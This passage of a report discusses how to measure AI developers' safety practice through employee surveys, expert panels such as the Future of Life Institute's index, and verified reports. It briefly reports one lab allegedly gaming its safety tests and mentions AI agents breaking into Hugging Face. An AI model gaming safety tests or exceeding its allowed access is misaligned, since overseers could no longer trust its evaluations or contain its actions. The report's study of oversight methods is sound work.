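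AIWI describes four checks to confirm that anonymous respondents work at these companies. It recruits through channels that give an initial indication of who people are and where they work, and it asks "trivial" questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for unusual patterns in how people move through the survey, and afterwards removes responses that contradict themselves or suggest bad faith. These checks should exclude most pranksters, but they would be less effective against someone who recently left the company or a loyal employee who fills in the survey several times.

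The checks also seem to conflict with AIWI's privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection", but writes in its answers to common questions that "We monitor metadata on survey completion". It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, and that timing and navigation data don't count. But completion times could help identify an employee whose company can see when she visited the survey site, and AIWI does tell people to use a personal device and a private network. If AIWI gave each company's staff a different link, the link would also reveal a respondent's employer even if she skipped that question. AIWI could resolve these problems by listing exactly what it records, who can see it and when it deletes it.

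AIWI promises to publish a report but gives no date, and it is unclear whether any results are out.

### Interviews and open letters

The best-known earlier attempt to collect staff views was a set of interviews by Gladstone AI for a report commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024. The company spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), one person described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed lab, and another feared that their lab couldn't contain a highly capable system. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests.

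These were serious allegations, and the last could have led an investigator to specific records. But Gladstone named neither the people nor the companies, so readers could not tell whether the problems were all at one lab or spread across several. Perrigo does not report how many of the 200 worked at AI companies or how Gladstone chose them. The interviews are also out of date, since the companies have replaced the models and many of the procedures those employees described.

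An open letter is even weaker evidence of how common a view is. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers publicly called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter recorded only support, and an employee who didn't sign might have disagreed, agreed but feared her manager, disliked one sentence or never seen it. The organisers also wrote the text to win support, whereas a survey writer should make it equally easy to agree and disagree. And because the letter was about what the industry should do next, it would not have shown whether companies follow their own testing rules even if every employee had signed.

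### Testing the questionnaire

Researchers should test their questions before running the survey. They can ask a few former employees, who know the work and risk less by answering, to think aloud as they answer. One might count a test as "shortened" if her team dropped some duplicate questions, while another might count only cuts made to meet a deadline. The researchers could then reword the question as "In the last six months, did you see anyone end a planned safety test early, or drop part of one, to meet a deadline?"

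Researchers also need to find out which climate questions measure the same thing. They can do this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If staff who say that managers reward caution also tend to say that managers listen to testers, both questions may reflect a single factor, such as management commitment to safety.

Morrow and colleagues started with 110 statements and randomly split their respondents in half. In the first half, they found nine factors, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training quality, which together accounted for 58% of the variation in answers. They then cut 50 statements that confused people, repeated others or were only weakly related to the rest, and checked the nine-factor structure on the second half. This check matters because patterns found by searching one set of answers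 may not appear in another. The fit was adequate, though one common index was 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 that many researchers treat as a minimum.

The nine factors were not very distinct. When Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers for each plant, management commitment correlated at 0.98 with the overall score, partly because it made up a third of the questionnaire. A researcher who found the same at AI companies should probably publish one climate score instead of nine. In any case, an AI survey with 150 respondents would be too small to analyse 60 statements reliably, so it should have far fewer.

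Event questions don't suit factor analysis, because there is no reason to expect their answers to correlate. For example, a company may skip a hacking test and still investigate every complaint.

Another check is to give the questionnaire to groups that should score differently. For example, a verifier may have found that one team repeatedly used models before their tests ended, while another always waited. If both teams give the same answers about testing, either the questions are poor or people on one team are not answering honestly. Such comparisons work best when respondents don't know which difference the researchers are looking for.

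### Whether colleagues agree

Safety climate is a shared perception, so researchers have to show that people in a group share it before they publish the group's average. LeBreton and Senter (2008) explain in *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* that researchers often use agreement statistics to justify combining individual answers.

The r_wg index compares how much a team's answers vary with how much they would vary if everyone answered at random:

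> r_wg = 1 − (variance of the team's answers ÷ variance of random answers)

If people answered a five-point scale at random, with each number equally likely, the variance of their answers would be (5² − 1) ÷ 12 = 2. Suppose five testers rate their managers' commitment to safety at 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their answers have a variance of 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, which many researchers would accept as agreement. If the testers had answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance would be 2.5 and r_wg would be −0.25, which researchers usually report as zero. The average of 3 would misrepresent the team, because its members work in different safety climates or see the same one very differently.

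The result depends heavily on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. People tend to give favourable answers about their employer even when they have no opinion. If indifferent staff would choose the five points 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25% of the time, the variance of random answers is 1.34, compared with 2 for evenly spread answers, and the first team's r_wg falls from 0.75 to 0.63. A researcher who wants to report agreement therefore has a reason to assume an even spread. O'Neill adds in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that the interpretation also depends strongly on the agreement statistic used. It would be best to choose both the statistic and the assumed distribution before seeing any answers.

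While r_wg is about one team, the intraclass correlation compares many. Let *W* be the average variance inside the groups, *k* the number of people in each group, and *B* the variance of the group averages multiplied by *k*. Then:

> ICC(1) = (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*)
>
> ICC(2) = (*B* − *W*) ÷ *B*

ICC(1) is roughly the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between groups. ICC(2) is the reliability of the group averages, and researchers often want it to be at least 0.70.

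ICC(1) and ICC(2) differed widely in the nuclear survey. Morrow and colleagues report that *B* was 3.71 times *W* for the overall score, with an average of 46 respondents per plant. Those figures give an ICC(1) of about 0.06, which means that about 94% of the variation was between people at the same plant. ICC(2) was still about 0.73, because averaging 46 people's answers removes most of the effect of individual differences. For the statements about personal responsibility, the same calculation gives an ICC(2) of only about 0.30.

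If AI companies differed from each other as little as nuclear plants did, researchers would need about 40 respondents per company to reach a reliability of 0.70. Ten respondents per company would give a reliability of about 0.37. AI companies may well differ more than the nuclear plants, which share a regulator and an industry body, but nobody has published data showing that they do.

Low agreement about an event is much less of a problem. If two of ten testers saw a colleague drop a test, the other eight might have been on another project.

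### The people who don't answer

Suppose 150 of a developer's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 90 of them say they approve of how the company handles safety. A newspaper might report 60% approval with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That margin accounts only for the chance variation in random samples, not for any difference between the employees who chose to answer and those who didn't.

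The other 850 staff could hold any view. True approval is 9% (90 out of 1,000) if none of them approve and 94% (940 out of 1,000) if they all do. Without some assumption about their views, the survey can't narrow this range. The width of the range is always the share of staff who did not answer, here 85 percentage points, so narrowing it to 20 points would require answers from 800 people.

Random selection alone doesn't remove the problem. Morrow and colleagues invited 6,333 workers, about 100 chosen at random from each plant, and sent an average of two reminders to those who hadn't replied. Although 48% responded, which is very good for a survey of this kind, more than half of the invited staff did not.

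A small follow-up can help more than another round of reminders to everyone. Researchers could pick 50 of the 850 people who didn't answer at random and try hard to reach them, with phone calls, a payment and an offer to talk outside work. If 40 of the 50 answer and 16 approve, approval in this group is between 32% and 52%, depending on the views of the ten who still refuse. Applying that range to all 850 and adding the 90 who approved in the first survey gives overall approval of between 36% and 53%, plus or minus about 12 points for sampling error. The first survey's 60% therefore looks rather high. Researchers have to know who has answered to run the follow-up, but they can store that list separately from the answers.

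Missing answers matter less for event questions when the aim is to find out whether something happened at all. If 12 of the 150 respondents truthfully report that they saw someone cut a test to meet a deadline, then at least 12 people saw it, whatever the 850 non-respondents would have said. Researchers may still miss breaches that only non-respondents saw.

AIWI's survey is open to anyone at six companies and doesn't require respondents to name their employer, so researchers could not calculate a response rate for each company. Its findings about barriers to speaking up could still be valuable. But if 70% of respondents report fearing retaliation, the share among all staff could be higher or lower, because frightened employees might be especially keen to answer a survey about whistleblowing or more likely to avoid it.

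### Hiding the answer behind a die

Some employees won't admit to seeing a breach, however strong the promise of anonymity. Randomized response protects them by making each answer ambiguous. The respondent privately rolls a die before she answers the question about shortened tests. She must answer yes if she rolls a 1, no if she rolls a 6, and truthfully if she rolls any other number.

Suppose 600 employees follow these rules and 180 of them, or 30%, answer yes. About 100 will have rolled a 1 and answered yes because of the die, and another 100 will have rolled a 6 and answered no. That leaves 80 real yeses among the 400 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff saw someone shorten a test. If *p* is the true share, the general formula is:

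> share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*
>
> *p* = (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20

A manager who saw one employee's yes could not be sure what it meant. In this example, 100 of the 180 people who answered yes really saw something, so her answer would raise the chance that she did from 20% to 56%. This gives her some protection, but not full protection. Respondents should use a real die, because a company or a researcher could record a number that software generates.

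The design makes the estimate less precise. If the same 600 people had answered directly and honestly, the margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage points, but with the die it is about 5.5. Researchers would need nearly three times as many respondents, around 1,770, to reach 3.2. With only 150 respondents, the margin with the die is about 11 points. The loss of precision is greater for rare events. If only 2% of staff had seen a shortened test, the design would need about 17 times as many respondents to match the precision of direct questions, and few AI companies have enough staff in the relevant jobs for that.

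Some people also refuse to give a false yes. If 30 of the 100 people who rolled a 1 answered no anyway, the estimate would fall from 20% to 12.5%. Because a yes doesn't prove that anything happened, investigators can't follow it up. Randomized response is therefore better for estimating the rate of a fairly common practice than for uncovering one serious breach.

### Whether climate scores track safety

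Nobody has compared staff surveys at AI developers with the developers' later safety records, but researchers have made this comparison many times in other industries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Groups of workers with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 across 13 results covering 421 groups. The correlation between individuals' own views of the climate and accidents was weaker, at −0.14 across 27 results covering 27,639 people. Both correlations are corrected for measurement error.

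A correlation of −0.39 is useful but far from decisive. Of two randomly chosen groups, the one with the better climate score would have the better accident record about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At −0.14, the figure would be about 54%. Averages probably predict accidents better because they reduce the effect of one person's bad mood or unusual job.

Workers who dislike their employer might both complain about the climate and report more injuries, which would create a correlation even if the climate had no effect. Christian and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. For groups, the link was stronger when the injury figures came from medical and official records (−0.42) than when they came from the workers themselves (−0.21). However, Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that official records miss up to two thirds of workplace injuries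 and illnesses in the United States.

Accidents can also change the safety climate, because people may decide after a colleague is injured that management never cared about safety. Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured injuries after the survey from those that measured them before. Group climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 (11 results), and past injuries predicted group climate slightly better, at −0.29 (10 results). The difference is too small to show that one direction is stronger, but the second correlation shows that a low score may partly reflect an accident staff already know about. If researchers had surveyed OpenAI's staff just after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the answers would have been hard to treat as a forecast of future incidents.

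The relationship also varied a lot between settings, and in some there may have been none. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Predictions got weaker as the period for counting injuries got longer, which is a reason to avoid yearly surveys in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

Injuries to staff are a poor parallel for AI risk, since an unsafe model doesn't usually hurt the engineers who trained it. The nuclear survey is closer because it deals with the safety of a complicated system. Morrow and colleagues got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and again in 2011. Here are eight of them, with asterisks for correlations that were statistically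 significant at the 5% level:

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
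| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Plants with better scores tended to run more safely, but the pattern is uneven, and Morrow and colleagues warn that it can't show that culture caused the results. The 2011 figures are a fairer test of prediction than the 2010 figures, because the survey took place between June and August 2010, when some of that year's shutdowns had already happened.

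This study will be hard to repeat with AI developers because there are so few of them. With nine companies, a correlation would have to be at least 0.67 in size to be statistically significant, and most of the nuclear correlations were half that or less. Researchers could instead compare teams within a company and check whether those with low climate scores go on to have more late tests or unapproved exceptions. For now, a low climate score is a reason to look more closely at an AI developer's practices, but it would be unfair to fine the company because of it.

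### Fear, shares, loyalty and coordination

Even well-tested questions fail if people have strong reasons not to answer them honestly. The most obvious reason is fear of dismissal or other consequences. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people he interviewed expected to lose influence over future decisions if they spoke out publicly. An earlier open letter, which Computer Weekly covered, asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who make risks public after other processes have failed.

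*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, suggests that whistleblower programmes work better when people can report anonymously and receive protection and a financial reward. Answering a survey is a much smaller step than disclosing something to a regulator, but the same measures could help. An outside body should hold the answers, and it should not publish results for groups so small that a manager could guess who said what. Researchers could pay everyone the same amount for finishing, whatever they answered. They could also survey recent leavers, who no longer have a manager to fear, although some will still be bound by agreements with the company.

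Employees' shares give them a different reason to be positive. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. An employee may worry that a terrible published score would lower the share price, even though her answer alone won't move it. Promising not to rank companies, as AIWI does, reduces this motive. Researchers who want a ranking could ask about shareholdings in broad bands and check whether people with more shares give more positive answers. If nearly everyone has a large holding, contractors might provide a comparison, though they see less and may be easier to dismiss.

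Even staff who own no shares may favour their employer out of loyalty. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described his former colleagues as people who understand the risks well but believe that no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who believes this might rate the company's safety highly because she is comparing it with competitors. Researchers can avoid this by asking whether her team followed a particular written rule instead of whether the company is responsible. Specific questions about what staff saw also make it harder for those who want the whole industry to stop to exaggerate the company's failings.

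Finally, people can coordinate their answers. A chief executive might send everyone the survey link with a reminder of the company's safety achievements, or a group of critics might share it among themselves. In the earlier example with 150 respondents, 30 extra favourable answers would raise approval from 60% to 67%. Morrow and colleagues asked senior managers at each plant to announce the survey and encourage people to take part. That probably helped the response rate, but staff at an AI company could also infer from such an announcement which answers their managers wanted.

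The best way to prevent repeat answers and limit the influence of organised groups is to invite a random sample of staff and give each person a single-use code. One system would check that the person is eligible, and another would accept their answer without identifying them. This requires a complete staff list, which the company may refuse to provide. If the survey uses an open link instead, researchers can still look for a burst of near-identical answers an hour after a company-wide email, and publish the results with and without them.

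## Surveys and panels of outsiders

Outsiders have less to fear from a developer than its staff do, and fewer reasons to be loyal to it. But most have never seen its safety practice, so a survey of them can easily measure the developer's reputation instead.

### What different outsiders can know

| Outsider | What they can know first-hand | What they usually can't know | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
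| Former staff | How their own team worked until they left | Anything that has happened since | They may be bitter, or still own shares |
| Contracted testers | How long they had the model, what they found and how the company responded | When staff began using the model | They may want another contract |
| Auditors | The records and people they examined | Practices outside the audit's scope | Confidentiality agreements limit what they can say |
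| Business customers | How the company handles faults they report | Almost everything before release | They may want to defend their choice of supplier |
| Academic experts | The quality of published tests and research | Whether staff follow the published rules | They rely on the company's own documents |
| The public | Their own experience of the products | Almost everything inside the company | News coverage shapes their views |

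Former staff can say the most about a rule such as testing every model before wide internal use. But a tester who left in January knows nothing about the models her old team tested in June, so a survey should ask former staff when they left and use their answers only for the period before that.

Contracted testers see less of the company but know a lot about how it treats them. A researcher could survey all of a developer's testers to find the shortest time any of them had with a model. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire leaves this out.

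Auditors have often seen more than any other outsider, but they should report what they know in their published findings, because researchers may count the same evidence twice if auditors also fill in a survey. Academic experts can judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability, which many of the company's own engineers could not do, but they mostly have to take the company's word that it waited for the results before releasing the model. A survey of the public can measure trust in a developer, but not the developer's safety practice.

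### Should, could and does

Measuring safety practice requires asking what a named developer does, but surveys of outsiders often ask what developers should do or how risky AI is. A respondent might be certain that companies should test models before staff use them, and that skipping the tests could be disastrous, without knowing whether OpenAI tested its last model before its staff used it.

In spring 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports 51 responses, 25 of them from people at such companies. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and have third parties audit their models.

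The researchers suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Few people object to "risk assessment" before they know who would do it and what it might delay. Respondents agreed less strongly with treating internal deployment like external deployment. The average response was 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 means "somewhat agree".

The survey also shows that what respondents think AI companies should do can differ widely from what the companies do. Respondents supported having a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, but the researchers found no public evidence that any of the companies had these. Company staff agreed with the 50 statements more strongly than academics did, but this is weak evidence of their employers' practices, since an engineer can support outside audits at a company that refuses them. The researchers write that it is not always clear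 how far companies follow the practices in the survey.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to TechTarget. They took part in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which they answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

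The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed that organisations and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts may therefore think that some useful precautions are not being taken, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which developers take which precautions. They describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The experts also gave developers of general-purpose AI some of the highest ratings for responsibility, but these ratings reflect what the experts expect of the companies and do not measure the companies' practice.

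A high risk estimate doesn't imply that developers are careless, because a technology can be dangerous even when its developers are careful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists expert ranking of risks separately from a review of how organisations respond to them, and anyone measuring safety practice should make the same distinction.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

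The best-known attempt to have outsiders judge named developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports, benchmark scores and the companies' questionnaire answers. They gave the same grading sheets, containing this evidence, to seven outside experts in AI and its governance.

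Each reviewer gave companies a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The sheets described absolute standards, so in principle every company could have got an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D−, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) each got an F.

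Not all of these small differences are meaningful. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a C to a C+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The overall score also covers much more than safety practice. The Safety Frameworks domain is mostly about written policy, and Current Harms includes benchmark results and military work. The Information Sharing grade depends partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Risk Assessment is closer to practice, because the institute tells reviewers to consider the assessments that companies carried out rather than their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in that domain, so most of Anthropic's lead comes from other domains.

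The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Suppose a company runs excellent tests of its own but lets no outsider check them. A reviewer who cares mostly about the tests might give it a B, and one who cares mostly about independence might give it a D, even though they agree on every fact. The average is a C, the same as if both had given it a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

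### Objections to the panel

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. These include professors Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Worried experts can still grade fairly, just as an engineer who fears meltdowns can inspect a nuclear plant. But experts who think extreme risks are remote might be more lenient toward a company that has no plan for them.

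The published grades allow a rough test of how much the panel's outlook matters. It should count most in the Existential Safety domain, where no company got better than a D+. Averaging the other five letter grades leaves the top four and bottom three companies in the same order, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places. The panel's outlook may therefore have lowered the scores without changing the ranking much, although it could have influenced grades in the other domains too.

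Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to a report published by NDTV. Mistral lets customers download and modify its models, and it told Axios that those customers can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the index's indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once they have their own copy. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

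Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the questionnaire. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, also cautioned against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed models. The lowest scorers include both xAI, whose models are closed, and DeepSeek, whose models are open.

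The Future of Life Institute defends its method by saying that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, searched for evidence in the same way for every company, and left the weights open so that experts could emphasise what they consider critical. It also explained Chinese regulation to the reviewers so that they wouldn't penalise Chinese companies merely for publishing fewer voluntary promises. It publishes the grading sheets, so anyone can check the evidence or regrade the companies.

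The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that giving them discretion makes grades less consistent. It could keep that discretion and still publish the spread of grades in each domain. Adding two or three qualified reviewers who are less worried about extreme risk would also show whether a reviewer's level of concern affects the grades.

### Seven readers of the same documents

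A panel of seven experts can be no more reliable than one expert if they all rely on the same false statement. Suppose a developer falsely writes that it finished testing a model before staff could use it. The statement goes into the grading sheet, and all seven reviewers give the company too high a grade because the company is their only source.

The effect on the average depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated. Let *σ*² be the variance of one reviewer's error, *n* the number of reviewers and *ρ* the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Then:

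> variance of the average error = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

This formula comes from adding up the errors. The seven reviewers' individual variances add up to 7*σ*². Each reviewer's error is also correlated with those of the other six, which adds 42 terms of *ρσ*² each. If *ρ* is 0.5, those terms add 21*σ*², so the variance of the total is 28*σ*². The average is the total divided by seven, so its variance is 28*σ*² ÷ 49, or about 0.57*σ*². If the errors were independent, it would be about 0.14*σ*².

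The number of independent reviewers who would give an equally precise average is:

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75

If one reviewer's grade is typically wrong by 0.6 points, the average grade from seven independent reviewers would typically be wrong by 0.23 points. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would typically be wrong by about 0.45 points. Recruiting more reviewers would then hardly help, because no number of them would give a more accurate average than two independent reviewers.

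The 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody outside the institute can estimate the real correlation while the grades are confidential. Even with the grades, researchers would need cases where they know what the company did, because reviewers also agree when they are right.

Some errors that reviewers share have little effect on a ranking. If all seven reviewers grade every company half a grade too harshly, the order stays the same. A false statement by one developer is worse because it raises only that developer's grade.

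Adding people with different sources of information helps far more than adding readers. Four outsiders, such as a former employee, a contracted tester, a customer and an academic, are worth about 3.1 independent raters if their errors correlate at only 0.1. That is more than the hundred readers in the example are worth. The calculation is simplified, since the outsiders' errors would probably also differ in size, but it shows why a researcher should spend money on finding a second source before hiring an eighth reviewer.

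Delphi studies can make the problem worse, because experts who see each other's answers may adopt each other's mistakes. Experts may also correct each other's mistakes, which is why Saeri and colleagues used the method. A Delphi study of a company's practice should therefore report the first-round answers, which experts give before they can influence each other, next to the final ones.

### Agreement, ignorance and sources

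Publishing an agreement statistic would at least show whether an average hides a dispute. Krippendorff's alpha suits a panel like the institute's because it works even when some reviewers skip some companies:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If alpha is low, the average may mean little, but a high alpha is less informative because seven people who believe the same false document will also agree closely.

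Reviewers, like staff, need to be able to say that they cannot judge. In the Future of Life Institute's index, reviewers disagreed about how to grade governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which disclose almost nothing. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported. All three got an F. A reader might take that grade as a sign of bad governance, when it partly reflects a lack of evidence.

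In the survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole company). The researchers concluded that many respondents hadn't understood the term.

A panel that lets reviewers answer "cannot judge" should report how often they did so for each company. Otherwise, a secretive developer could get a good average score based on just two practices it chose to reveal.

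A survey should also ask people how they know. The options could be "I saw it", "someone who saw it told me", "I read it in a company document", "I read it in the news" and "I am inferring it". Suppose 30 outsiders say that a developer let staff use a model before its tests ended. If 26 of them read the same news article, three heard it from the same former employee and one tested the model, the 30 answers come from at most three separate sources. If the former employee was also the journalist's source, they come from two.

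### Rating fictional companies

Reviewers can also agree about a company and still give it different grades, because one person's "adequate" is another's "poor". One way to detect this is to have everyone rate the same fictional companies, using short descriptions that survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. For example:

> Company F tests every new model for hacking ability. For two of its last five models, 300 employees had access for a week before the tests ended. The head of testing knew about this and approved it. Nobody outside the company has seen the results.

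Suppose a strict reviewer gives Company F a 2 out of 5 and a lenient one gives it a 4. If each gives a real developer the same score as Company F, both consider the developer about as good as Company F, even though their scores differ. If both give the developer a 3, the strict reviewer thinks it is better than Company F and the lenient one thinks it is worse, even though their scores match.

Political scientists have found that such corrections can reverse a result, although no comparable evidence exists for AI companies. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although only Mexico had competitive national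 elections. When the researchers compared each person's answer about themselves with that person's ratings of the same set of fictional characters, the order reversed.

The method assumes that reviewers all understand the descriptions of fictional companies in the same way, and that they grade real companies by the same standard. A reviewer who dislikes a developer might grade it more strictly than the fictional companies. The descriptions should therefore not resemble any real company closely enough for reviewers to recognise it.

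### The Varieties of Democracy model

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has developed a more complete method. It asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters that are hard to count, such as how independent their judges are. It usually seeks at least five experts for each question about a country in a given year and combines their answers with a statistical model instead of taking an average.

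Applied to AI companies, the model would assume that each expert perceives a company's true level of practice with some error:

> what the expert perceives = the company's true level + the expert's error

The expert then picks a grade by comparing that perception with her own cut-off points. Suppose a company's true level is 0.6 and two experts both perceive it correctly, but one calls anything above 0.2 "good" while the other requires 1.0. They will give different grades, and averaging would treat this as disagreement about the company. The model estimates the companies' levels, the experts' cut-offs and the size of each expert's errors together, so it can attribute the different grades to the experts' different cut-offs. It also gives an uncertainty range for each company.

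The model can compare experts' cut-offs only if the experts rate some of the same things. Most of V-Dem's experts specialise in one country, so the project asks some of them to rate other countries and also uses descriptions of fictional cases. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade the same nine companies within a domain, so their ratings overlap much more. Former employees usually know only one developer from the inside, so the fictional cases would be essential for them.

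The model also needs many ratings. The institute's scale has 13 grades, so it has 12 cut-offs per reviewer, or 84 for seven reviewers. But seven reviewers can give nine companies at most 63 grades in one domain. V-Dem handles sparse data partly by assuming that experts' cut-offs are similar, but an AI panel should also use fewer grades. With a four-point scale, seven reviewers would have only 21 cut-offs.

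Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, tested models of this kind on V-Dem's data and on simulated expert ratings, for which they knew the right answers. The models outperformed simple averages when experts differed in their accuracy and their use of the scale, and generally performed well when experts did not differ. This is good evidence that such models can correct for experts who grade strictly or leniently.

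The standard model can't correct for a mistake that all the experts share. It treats their remaining errors as independent, so its estimate would be too certain if seven experts had read the same false statement. It also estimates each expert's accuracy partly from how well they agree with the others. If six reviewers believe a company's documents and a former tester knows from experience that the documents are wrong, the model may rate the tester as the unreliable one. Researchers should therefore analyse answers from people with inside knowledge separately from answers from people who have only read about the company.

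V-Dem itself has been accused of relying on experts who share a bias. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found little sign of a recent global decline in democracy in indicators more objective than expert ratings, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disputed this, partly because such indicators miss much of what democracy involves.

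The same question arises about the AI Safety Index. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, four got a lower overall grade in July 2026 and only one got a higher grade. The four companies' practice may have worsened, but the institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer, and the reviewers had read six more months of alarming news about AI. Having the panel grade Company F in every edition would help separate these explanations. If Company F's grade fell from a C to a D while its description stayed the same, that would suggest the reviewers had become stricter.

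## Combining surveys with verified reports

Comparing a staff survey with a verified report can reveal mistakes in either one, but only if both cover the same practice at the same developer in the same period. A study that compares them this way is a paired assessment. As of late November 2026, no published programme appears to have done one at an AI developer.

AIWI collects some of the information this approach needs. It surveys staff about raising concerns, and in a separate campaign it rates how openly companies publish their whistleblowing policies, but not how well those policies work. AIWI doesn't compare companies in its survey, so outsiders can't check a company's policy against its staff's experience.

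The Future of Life Institute has the developers' answers but no staff survey. Its description of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". For now, it judges each company's reporting culture mainly from press reports, legal disputes and leaders' statements. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff and periodically reassess safety culture. The same team would also read the company's records, and one source could affect how it interprets the other, so the interviews would not amount to a separate survey.

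A paired assessment is still a proposal, although people have tried most of its parts. Developers have answered detailed questionnaires, METR has examined internal records, and researchers have surveyed random samples of staff at nuclear plants. Nobody knows yet how well the parts would work together at an AI company.

### Running a paired assessment

Combining surveys with verified reports requires an organiser independent of the developers and two teams, one to run the surveys and the other to verify the developer's report. The teams must not share information until both have filed their results.

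The organiser begins by choosing the practices. Each should matter for safety, leave records that a verifier can examine, and be visible to enough staff for a survey to measure it. Testing a model before wide internal use meets all three conditions. Protecting a model from theft matters too, but most employees would not know how well the company does it, so it should be assessed only by a verifier. Three or four practices are probably enough for a first attempt.

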